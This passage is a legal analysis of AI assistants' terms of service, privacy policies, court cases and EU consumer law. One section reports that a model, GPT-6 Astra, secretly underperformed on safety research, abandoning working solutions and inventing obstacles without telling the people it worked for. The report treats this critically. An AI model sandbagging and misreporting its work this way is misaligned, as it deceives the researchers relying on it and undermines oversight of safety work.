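His own argument starts from the fact that Fourth Amendment rights are rights against the government, while terms of service settle what a company and its customer owe each other. Two flatmates who walk in and out of each other's bedrooms have not invited the police in, and writing their arrangement down in legal language wouldn't change that. Courts already treat other standard contracts this way. In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a man driving a rental car did not lose his expectation of privacy in it just because he breached the rental contract, which didn't list him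 as a driver. Tenants who break their lease also keep their protection until the landlord evicts them.

Kerr also found that many citations in the rulings he opposes lead back to cases about government employees, whose office computers are subject to the government's own policies. In such workplaces, the state itself tells staff to expect no privacy, whereas a notice from Dropbox comes from a private company. The court in *Adkinson* supported its idea of advance consent with a case about room inspections at a public university. The judges seem to have borrowed a rule for government workplaces without noticing its limits, so these precedents deserve less weight than their number suggests.

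Kerr also rejects the idea that clicking "I agree" is consent to a police search. Consent in search law depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from an exchange with an officer, and signing up for a service involves no such exchange. He also cites the NameDrop experiment, in which most students agreed to terms that required them to hand over a first-born child. If nobody thinks those students consented to that, it is hard to say that other users consented to a search.

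Kerr's argument protects users more from what a company writes in its terms than from what it does. Police may search a shared space with the permission of someone who actually uses it jointly. A landlord can't give that permission for a tenant's flat, but Kerr leaves open whether an internet company that scans its users' files could give it for those files. The question is harder with AI companies because they may train on chats and have staff read some of them, and a prosecutor could argue that this is joint use. The landlord still seems the closer comparison, since a company that samples a few conversations for review isn't using any one person's account as its own.

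OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to report users to the police. If OpenAI decides to do so independently, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply, so no waiver is necessary. If the police asked OpenAI to search a user's conversations, the Fourth Amendment would still apply.

### *Maher* and the word "may"

In October 2024 the Second Circuit came close to Kerr's position in *United States v. Maher*. Google's software had matched a file in Ryan Maher's account to a known image of child sexual abuse, and a police investigator opened the file without a warrant. The government argued that Google's terms had already ended Maher's expectation of privacy. The court held that warning users that Google "may" review their content did not end that expectation against the government. Maher still lost because the police had acted in good faith.

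This is an important precedent for chatbot users, because AI companies' terms also let them review conversations. But the judges looked at the wording of Google's terms, so a prosecutor could argue that a contract with firmer wording should be treated differently. In *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 case about email, the Sixth Circuit also thought a sweeping enough agreement might defeat a user's expectation of privacy, though it doubted this would happen often. In Kerr's view, no wording should defeat that expectation.

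Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* is harder to reconcile with Kerr's view. Kerr concludes that private agreements can neither create Fourth Amendment rights nor take them away, whereas Gorsuch used Google's agreement as evidence that Chatrie had such a right. Gorsuch's approach helps users whose terms call the data theirs and let them delete it, but it also gives a company some power to weaken their case by rewriting the terms.

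### Queries allegedly sent to Meta and Google

The terms matter more when a user sues the company itself, because they are meant to govern the relationship between user and company. Kerr's objection therefore no longer applies, and consent can be a complete defence. The judge still has to decide whether the user agreed and what the agreement covered.

A ChatGPT user is suing OpenAI in federal court in Southern California, alleging that the company wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff on 19 August to dismiss the case. It argued that all the claims fail because the user consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which state that information about ChatGPT use, including prompts, "may be disclosed to third parties". Huff had not ruled when MediaPost reported the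 filing two days later, and the allegations remain unproven.

OpenAI's argument relies on its terms and privacy policy together, although its current terms exclude the privacy policy from the contract. OpenAI could reply that a user can consent to a disclosure without a contract if she knew about the practice and kept using the service. It would then matter whether she had seen the policy.

"Third parties" is also broad enough to cover both the firm that hosts OpenAI's servers and an advertising company, and a user could accept one without accepting the other. If the current policy's limit on what some marketing partners may receive applied to her data, she could argue that her actual queries went beyond it. General wording doesn't always end a case early, as Google found before Judge Koh. A sign-up screen with an easily missed notice may not bind the user, as xAI found with Grok.

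### What five assistants disclose about readers and advertising

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies, help pages and settings of five assistants in February 2026. He did not audit the companies' practices. The table covers only consumer plans.

| Assistant | How long the company keeps chats that people have reviewed | Ads in the chat | Sharing beyond the assistant's own staff |
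|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No separate period stated | Yes, in a US test on the Free and Go plans | Vendors and affiliates |
| Gemini | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat | No | Vendors and other Google services, such as Maps |
| Claude | Up to two years if flagged for safety | No | Vendors and affiliates |
| Grok | No separate period stated | None disclosed | Vendors and related companies, including X |
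| DeepSeek | No separate period stated | None disclosed | Vendors; unclear for affiliates |

All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations, and users usually can't find out whether anyone has read theirs. Google and Anthropic separate chats from the user's account before reviewers read them. This helps, but a story about a divorce or a dispute at work may still identify the user.

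Google gives the plainest warning, telling Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis praises this as a warning in the interface, although it is on a support page that users have to open. He also notes its limits under EU law, since a task force of European data protection authorities has said that companies may not shift their responsibility onto users by making them answerable for what they type. The warning may change what users predict will happen to their chats, but Google still has to justify what it does with them.

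All five companies also promise in some form not to sell personal data. Christakis takes these promises seriously but points out that they don't cover contractors who handle chats on the company's behalf. Under EU law, these contractors must follow the company's instructions, and some of them do safety work that protects users. He objects that policies list "vendors" or "service providers" without explaining which of them can see conversations in readable form. Someone who agrees to share chats with "service providers" may picture a data centre rather than a person reading them.

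A lawsuit filed in September 2026 also concerns outside reviewers. A company that cites its terms to defend outside review has a better argument if the terms mention human readers than if they mention only vendors.

Advertising raises a different problem, because the advertiser may never see the chat. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 and says that advertisers receive only aggregate figures on how their ads perform. OpenAI chooses which ads to show and, unless the user turns personalisation off, may use past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories about the user to do so. Someone who read the policy only to find out who receives their conversations could miss this use. They might also have relied on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in May 2024 called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort.

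Few people seem to want their most sensitive information used this way. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, cited by Christakis, only 5% accepted the sale or sharing of health information they gave chatbots for purposes such as targeted advertising, and just under 29% accepted its use for training. The question covered sharing as well as advertising, so it doesn't directly measure reactions to ads that OpenAI selects itself. In the EU, consent may not matter for some of these ads, because the Digital Services Act bans the platforms it covers from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion, and users can't waive that ban by agreeing to terms.

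### Selling the conversations

A company can also pass on chats by selling them with the rest of its business. In October 2026, attorneys general objected to a bankruptcy sale of chat data from Character.AI, where people talk with AI characters. Users of such a service have no say in who buys the company they may have chosen to confide in.

Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders, a sale that breaks this promise needs a judge's approval, and the court must first appoint an ombudsman to assess the effect on customers' privacy. A policy that allows such transfers can avoid this requirement, so one sentence that few customers read may determine how closely anyone examines the sale.

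When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its policy had a general clause about business transfers. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell their genetic data. The judge approved the sale to a nonprofit led by one of the company's founders. The states' argument would fit chat data too, because people who accept such a clause probably don't imagine a stranger buying their conversations. Whether bankruptcy law requires a privacy ombudsman depends on the policy in force when the case begins, which may not be the one a user saw when signing up.

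## Can the terms define how the assistant behaves?

A privacy policy at least describes what a company does with conversations. The contract for an AI assistant contains much less about how the assistant will behave, apart from warnings and rules about what users may ask for. People learn how ChatGPT or Claude behaves by using it, from advertising and, in a few cases, from behaviour documents, in which developers describe how they want their models to act. When an assistant disappoints or harms someone, the company is more likely to cite the contract than any of these sources.

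### What the contracts promise

Outside Europe, OpenAI has users agree that answers "may not always be accurate" and that they will check an answer before using or sharing it. OpenAI provides the service "as is", meaning with whatever faults it has, and disclaims any warranty (a legally binding assurance) that the service is free of errors or fit for a particular purpose. Anthropic does the same in its main consumer terms. It adds a useful warning that an answer can be wrong even when its detail makes it look right, and tells users not to rely on anything they haven't confirmed independently. Users who confirmed everything before relying on it would lose much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

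Neither contract guarantees users a particular model. Anthropic describes the features of a paid subscription when the customer orders it, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will stay available, and it may change or withdraw the service without notice. If OpenAI closes a service, it will give notice and refund what users have prepaid, but it offers no such refund if it keeps the service running with a worse model.

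Both companies promise more where consumer law is stricter, as OpenAI's European terms and Anthropic's terms under English law show.

| Terms | Quality of the service | Changes for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | "As is" | 30 days' notice of harmful changes to the terms, but none promised for changes to the service |
| OpenAI, Europe and UK | "Reasonable skill and care", and a legal guarantee for consumers in the European Economic Area | 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users |
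| Anthropic, main consumer terms | "As is" | May change the service without notice |
| Anthropic, UK | "As is", apart from users' legal rights | 30 days' notice where feasible, and a refund for the unused part of a subscription bought on its website |

Anthropic's terms offer Claude "as is" to a subscriber in Texas, while a British subscriber keeps the legal right to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. Both use the same assistant, so the "as is" clause is poor evidence of how well Anthropic expects Claude to work.

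### Two studies of AI terms

Pandit and colleagues measured how common such clauses are. They saved the terms of six assistants as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two of the assistants came from large technology companies, two from outside the US and two from newer US developers. Two people read each set of terms with a list of 59 questions about topics such as quality, liability and training. In 57 cases only one of the two reported an answer, and in 29 they reported different answers. A colleague with experience of legal terms then settled the disagreements. If researchers with a checklist disagree this often, an ordinary user is unlikely to understand all of the terms correctly.

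All six companies reserve the right to change the service without notice, even though they promise notice of changes to the terms. All six also make the user solely responsible for both the questions and the answers, and may suspend an account if an answer breaks their rules. The user has limited control over the answers, because the company chose the training data and adds its own hidden instructions to what the user types. None of the six explains how a user could keep an answer within the rules. A user could therefore be liable for a passage that infringes copyright without any practical way of recognising the infringement.

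Pandit and colleagues conclude that either the services can't reach a decent quality or the companies are using disclaimers to avoid their responsibilities. Another possibility is that an assistant answers most questions well but fails unpredictably on a few, so no company could sensibly guarantee every answer. That would justify a warning about accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why a company won't describe what a subscription includes or commit to keeping it stable, since the company controls both.

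The study also makes OpenAI's position in Europe look worse than it is. It reports "as is" disclaimers for every company except Google, but OpenAI's European terms have no general "as is" clause. OpenAI may have revised those terms since the study, or the researchers may have counted its service terms, which offer beta features "as-is".

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues looked mainly at what companies forbid in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). They collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. Starting with Anthropic's, which were the most extensive, they entered each clause in a table and checked whether the others had an equivalent. Of 15 broad categories of rules, only four appeared in all five sets: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety and abuse of the platform. The categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's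 headings, which makes those two companies look more thorough, and a longer list of prohibitions doesn't show that an assistant is safer.

The "gray areas" in the title are mostly legitimate research that the rules may forbid. OpenAI bans national security work without its approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting approval. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, which many social scientists study.

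Their best evidence that terms don't define behaviour is that Grok produced sexualised images of children when users asked, even though xAI's child safety rules prohibited such images. Users could learn from the rules what they were not allowed to request, but not reliably what Grok would do.

### Advertising and behaviour documents

Davidson and colleagues also compared the terms with what the companies were selling. In its service terms, OpenAI said it did not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. On 7 January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and announced that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI could reply that answering a question about a rash is not diagnosing it, but many users would miss that distinction, especially when the product is called ChatGPT Health.

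Anthropic's case is easier to defend. Its rules require a qualified person to oversee high-risk uses such as healthcare, and the Claude for Healthcare product it announced that month is for organisations that could provide that oversight.

Companies aim their advertising at customers. Far fewer ordinary users read behaviour documents, but these contain much more detail. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers topics such as honesty, conflicting instructions and safety, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar purpose. It is doubtful that either text gives users anything they could enforce.

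OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually written for behaviour up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. A user who treats the Model Spec as a description of ChatGPT will therefore sometimes be wrong.

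Some passages instead concern OpenAI's own conduct, and the company calls these "public commitments". One is never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Others concern its intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI has less excuse for breaking these commitments because it can control its own conduct in a way that it can't control the model's behaviour.

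Turning such a commitment into a contractual right would still be hard. OpenAI's main terms outside Europe don't mention the Model Spec, and a clause makes them "the entire agreement" apart from terms for particular services. They also require users to comply with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies" that OpenAI makes available. Documents outside the main text can thus create duties for the user more easily than for OpenAI. OpenAI's European terms have no entire-agreement clause.

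ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, argues that the Model Spec is already part of the rules. It quotes a version of OpenAI's usage policies under which the models are "governed by our model spec". But that phrase describes how OpenAI manages its models, and a judge would probably want clearer wording before treating the whole Model Spec as promises to users.

When Anthropic published the current version of its constitution in January 2026, it similarly wrote that it didn't intend the text to be "a rigid legal document". It was explaining why it prefers judgment to fixed rules when training Claude, so the remark doesn't settle what users may claim. But the constitution is written primarily for Claude and secondarily for human readers, and it covers only the general-access models. In it, Anthropic promises to be open about ways Claude departs from the company's intentions, for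 instance in its technical reports on new models. Under Anthropic's UK terms, a document is part of the agreement only if it is "expressly incorporated by reference".

Critics think the constitution's format misleads people. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls the constitution a tool for training a model, not a source of legal liability, and warns that its grand ethical language may create false expectations. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that talk of a constitution can obscure who holds power over Claude and who is accountable for it. Political constitutions limit the people in power, whereas Anthropic wrote this one and can rewrite it. Even so, publishing the text gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and a false public commitment can be deceptive under consumer protection law even if it is not part of a contract.

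### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They claim in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company was negligent.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that Adam's chat history showed earlier suicidal thoughts and other risk factors. It also relied on its terms. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI cited its usage policies, which "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm". Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI also cited its age rules and its limit on liability. The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its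 terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

In reply, Edelson identifies the main weakness in the argument from the usage policies. A rule against discussing self-harm is an instruction to the user, but the lawsuit is about how ChatGPT responded. If breaking the rule were a complete defense, a company could excuse any dangerous design by forbidding the situation in which it fails. California law generally lets a manufacturer escape liability for misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and a company that wrote a rule about self-harm will struggle to argue that it never foresaw users raising the subject. OpenAI's argument about causation does not depend on the terms.

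The limit on liability has problems too. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), California's supreme court held that a car dealer's contractual limits on its liability made no difference to a product liability claim over a crash. That precedent helps the Raines if ChatGPT counts as a product, which is debatable. The parents are also suing for their own loss, and not as ChatGPT users. The terms bear more directly on the claims they bring on Adam's behalf, but he was a minor, and minors can usually cancel a contract.

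No ruling on these defences is known. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general announced more lawsuits, filed separately, accusing OpenAI of various violations. Terms of use are little help against a state enforcing its own laws, because the state never agreed to the terms.

### A chatbot's mistake and a reduced subscription

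In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

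Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was reliable and another was not. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not submit the relevant part, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

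The decision doesn't bind other courts, and its relevance to AI assistants is easy to overstate. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about Air Canada's own fares. When someone asks ChatGPT about an airline's fares, OpenAI has no special knowledge of them and has told its users to check. *Moffatt* would be a closer match if an assistant gave wrong information about its own maker, for example if it wrongly told a subscriber that she could have a refund or that the company would not train on her chats. A general warning about accuracy would be a weak defence there, because the company knows the correct answer and asking the assistant is a natural way to find it.

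Two users of Perplexity, an AI search and research tool, brought a proposed class action in June 2026, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*. They allege that the company drew customers into fixed-term subscriptions and then "dramatically" reduced what they could use, midway through the term and without notice.

A company in that position would want a clause like Anthropic's, which guarantees no particular feature. Read literally, such a clause would let a company sell a year of its best research tool and withdraw most of it in the second month. But US contract law normally requires a company to use this discretion in good faith, and the sales page may have promised something definite. The company can fairly say that AI services change quickly and that it can't freeze one for a year. But a customer who has paid for the year can't respond to a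 cut by taking her money elsewhere, so notice and a refund matter more than on a monthly plan.

### Two behaviours that the terms left out

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, and disclosed this in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The motive was reasonable, since Anthropic had restricted a related model that spring because that model could hack software. Still, someone who chose Fable 5 for its abilities could get an answer from the weaker model.

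Users could not have predicted the rerouting from Anthropic's consumer terms. ConductAtlas found that the terms still carried the date 8 October 2025 more than four months after the launch. Their clauses on changing features probably permit the rerouting, but only in general language. Users who saw the announcement could have predicted it. A label on each rerouted answer would be more useful than the terms or the announcement, because the affected user would see it while deciding how far to trust the answer.

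GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing that it was doing so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research into making models more capable, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

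OpenAI publicly disclosed what it had found, but the model's responses had not revealed this to the people it was working for. A warning that answers "may not always be accurate" prepares users for mistakes but gives them no reason to suspect that an assistant is holding back and making up excuses. The usual advice to check the answer is also less helpful, because a researcher may believe an invented obstacle is real and drop a promising idea.

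OpenAI's Model Spec describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override, so a reader would have wrongly expected Astra to be truthful. The Model Spec was more useful as a standard than as a forecast, because anyone who had read it could recognise the concealment as a fault. OpenAI's terms offer no such standard, and their "as is" clause covers an honest mistake and a concealed lack of effort equally.

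### The European standard for digital services

EU law sets a minimum standard for what a digital service must do, whatever the contract promises. The Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770), which has applied since January 2022, covers consumers who pay. It also covers those who provide personal data instead, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal duties. A free account is therefore likely to be covered if the company uses its conversations to train a model.

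The service must match its contract and also meet an objective test. It must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of its type. It must also have the qualities and performance, including continuity and security, that are normal for that type and that consumers may reasonably expect. In judging what consumers may reasonably expect, a court takes into account the company's public statements, particularly advertising. A statement does not bind the company if the company proves, for example, that the statement could not have influenced the decision to sign up.

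This rule gives advertising and behaviour documents a legal role even if the contract excludes them. An advertisement promising reliable help with tax returns would count towards what customers could expect. The Model Spec might also count, since it is a public statement, but OpenAI could argue that hardly any consumer chose ChatGPT because of it. OpenAI could also argue that it had already warned readers that its models don't fully match the text.

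A company can offer less than the objective standard only if it specifically informs the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract, for instance by ticking a box. An "as is" clause that users accept with the rest of the terms meets neither condition. A separate box might meet both if it stated that the assistant cannot perform a specific task that competing assistants normally can.

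The standard doesn't require perfect answers, because consumers can't reasonably expect an assistant to do what no assistant can do. If every assistant on the market invents sources now and then, doing so may count as normal. The remedies are modest. The consumer can ask the company to fix the service and, if that fails, end the contract or, on a paid plan, get a price reduction. The right to end the contract adds little for someone with a free account, who could already leave at any time. National law decides whether the consumer can also claim compensation.

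The directive helps consumers most when a service gets worse. A company that wants to change an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard must have a valid reason stated in the contract. It must inform consumers clearly and charge nothing extra. If the change harms their use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must tell them in advance. They have 30 days to end the contract without charge, unless they can keep the old version. Those who leave get back any money they paid for the remaining period. If a European consumer proved facts like those alleged against Perplexity, the lack of notice would be a serious problem for the company.

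OpenAI's European terms list reasons for changes, including "Changes we make in the usual course of developing our Services". That could describe almost any change, so a court might not accept it as a valid reason. Consumers can also challenge it under the rules on unfair terms.

For these two models, the directive favours Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic announced the rerouting when it launched Fable 5, which affected what new customers could reasonably expect. Nobody could reasonably expect Astra to hide poor work, but the people most likely to be harmed by this were professional researchers, and the directive protects consumers acting outside their profession.

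### Product liability

When a product physically injures someone, a different EU law applies. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. The 1985 directive it replaces had the same rule, but lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet.

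A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's introductory text, a company can't avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect. Anthropic's cap on its liability would therefore have no effect on a valid claim of this kind.

The claim must concern death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. A bad investment tip that only costs the user money is not covered. The introductory text states that information is not a product, so an AI company may argue that the harm came from the content of an answer rather than from a product. A family in the Raines' position would reply that they were complaining about the design of a system that kept producing such answers. The user's own fault can still reduce what the company pays,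 and the company could cite a broken usage rule as evidence of that fault.

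## Do users on different plans get different protection?

Two people who ask the same model the same question can have different rights over the conversation because they use different plans. AI companies promise much more to business customers than to individuals. Individuals who pay for a subscription get a more capable service, or more of it, but usually the same rules on training and deletion as free users.

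### The plans compared

Companies offer free and paid consumer plans, as well as business plans in which an employer manages its staff's accounts. Developers can use an API to send prompts from their own software to a model and receive answers. Some API customers get zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them.

The table covers 2026, except for the deletion rule for ChatGPT Business, which comes from June 2025, when OpenAI called that plan Team. The Gemini row reflects Google's consumer policies as of February.

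| Plan | Trains on chats by default? | How long the company keeps chats | Who may read them | Ads | Promise of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Yes, with an opt-out | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers | Yes, in some countries | No sale of data |
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | Yes, with an opt-out | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers | No | No sale of data |
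| ChatGPT Business | No | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | At least the employer's administrators | No | Data "always remains confidential" |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Customer decides | At least the customer's administrators | No | Data "always remains confidential" |
| OpenAI API | No | Usually 30 days, longer for some features | OpenAI, when checking for abuse | Not applicable | Data "always remains confidential" |
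| OpenAI API with zero data retention | No | Not kept, with exceptions | Nobody at OpenAI, with exceptions | Not applicable | Data "always remains confidential" |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, with an opt-out | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to five years if used for training | Some Anthropic staff | No | No sale of data |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | No | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | The employer, and Anthropic staff who need to | No | Contract treats chats as confidential |
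| Anthropic API | No | 30 days | Anthropic staff who need to | Not applicable | Contract treats chats as confidential |
| Anthropic API with zero data retention | No | Not kept, with exceptions | Nobody, unless an exception applies | Not applicable | Contract treats chats as confidential |
| Gemini, consumer | Yes, with an opt-out | Up to three years for reviewed chats, even if deleted | Google's reviewers | No | No sale of data |

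OpenAI's statement that data "always remains confidential" appears on a sales page, *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, while Anthropic's promise is in its contract. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", and that content is the customer's confidential information. If a court or the law compels Anthropic to disclose it, the company will tell the customer, unless the law forbids this, and help the customer fight or narrow the demand. The disclosure section of OpenAI's US consumer policy offers individuals nothing similar.

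Someone on a consumer plan who turns training off gets nearly the same protection as a business customer gets by default, but has to find the setting first. Some exceptions apply to both kinds of plan. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for two years and the safety scores for seven, according to *How long do you store my data?* and its business counterpart, *How long do you store my organization's data?* An employee can also weaken the employer's protection by accident. *How do you use personal data in model training?* says Anthropic may train on material that business users report with a thumbs up or down.

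Not all business customers get the same terms, either. In its January 2026 list of commitments, OpenAI (2026) gives Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers control over how long it keeps their data, but does not mention ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations.

### What an individual subscription buys

Anthropic applies the same data rules to Claude Free, Pro and Max, so its most expensive individual plan offers no more privacy than the free one. ChatGPT Plus and Pro remove advertising but keep the free plan's training default and deletion period.

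ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month and still has ads. Euronews (2026) reported that when OpenAI introduced them in the United States, some subscribers objected that a paid service should have none. Free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that Go subscribers don't have this option, so to avoid ads they would have to switch to the free plan first or move to a more expensive one.

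OpenAI may also share less of Plus users' data with marketing partners by default. It shares identifiers, such as a scrambled version of a user's email address, with these partners so that it can promote its own products elsewhere. According to a WIRED report that appears in askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, the setting that allows this was on by default in two free accounts and off in one Plus and one Enterprise account. This suggests that OpenAI may set the default by plan, though four accounts are too few to establish that.

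### How firm is zero data retention?

Zero data retention is the strongest protection in the table, but OpenAI's API customers need prior approval to use it, and some features store data even for approved customers. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report such material. It can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. If it does this to investigate a severe risk, its staff may read flagged content.

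When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this rule overrides any zero-retention commitment the customer already had. A bank with such a commitment could keep it only by staying on older models.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic was backing away from its data retention requirement after enterprises complained that it made the best models hard to use with sensitive information. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a competing system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's replacement lets customers store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, and automated systems send warnings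 to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers with helping to design the replacement, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still described 30-day retention as the default for the newest models, with a temporary exception for eligible customers.

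Like consumers, business customers face terms that the company can rewrite, in Anthropic's case on 30 days' notice. But enough business customers objected, with enough money at stake, that they got a different product. Consumers who disliked Anthropic's 2025 move to train on their data by default could turn the setting off or leave.

### Where the user lives

OpenAI extended ChatGPT's ads to 31 European countries in August 2026. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI needs a user's consent to personalise the ads. In the United States, personalisation is on until the user turns it off. The US policy, unlike the European one, also lists marketing partners among the recipients of personal data.

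Training differs much less between the two regions. OpenAI's default setting in both allows it to train on consumer chats. In Europe, it relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis instead of asking for consent, and users there can also object under data protection law.

Some business customers can choose the region where their content is stored instead of accepting the one they live in. OpenAI offers eligible organisations storage in Europe, Japan and several other places, and charges 10% extra for this on newer API models.

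### The orders in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and it and other plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order to preserve data applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and to API customers without zero data retention. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. API customers with zero data retention were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve. A Pro subscriber who deleted a conversation about a divorce, or a small company on the Team plan, therefore had no more protection from the order than a free user. OpenAI had not broken its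 terms, which allowed it to keep data when the law required, but few people who delete a conversation expect it to be kept because of a copyright lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it was still storing some chats from April to September that the newspaper continued to demand. A small legal and security team controlled those chats. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

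In a separate order in November 2025, Wang required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but later wanted to search it and produce only the relevant chats. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so these were not the chats OpenAI had kept under the preservation order. Stein thought that removing the identifying details and limiting who could see the chats protected users sufficiently. He also gave weight to users having voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, and Judge Rakoff cited that reasoning six weeks later in *Heppner*.

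### One legal question, four users

Suppose a woman in New York is about to lose her job. Her employer offers three months' pay if she gives up any legal claims. She tells an AI assistant what her manager said about her pregnancy and asks whether she should sign the agreement.

If she uses ChatGPT's free plan, OpenAI may train on the conversation unless she has opted out. It may also show her an ad based on what she is discussing. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, such as health and politics. Her pregnancy might make the chat sensitive, but a dispute at work might not. Under the reasoning in *Heppner*, attorney-client privilege doesn't cover the exchange because ChatGPT is not a lawyer. *Warner* suggests that the exchange could be work product if she is already preparing to sue without a lawyer. But as Curl and Kshirsagar point out, that protection doesn't cover someone who just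 wants to understand a contract.

A user who upgrades to ChatGPT Plus stops seeing ads, but her legal position doesn't change. No known ruling on privilege has depended on whether the user was paying.

If she types the question into her employer's ChatGPT Business account, OpenAI won't train on it by default. But the account's administrators may be able to read it, and they work for the company she may want to sue. Anthropic requires its business customers to tell staff that the employer can access and control what staff enter. The confidentiality terms in these contracts protect the customer, which is her employer. For this question, the business plan is probably the worst of the four choices, although it has better data terms than either consumer plan.

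Finally, she could ask her own lawyer, whose firm uses an AI tool under a business contract with zero data retention. Ordinary attorney-client privilege covers her message, and the lawyer has a professional duty to protect it. The firm may enter the message into the tool if it takes reasonable precautions.

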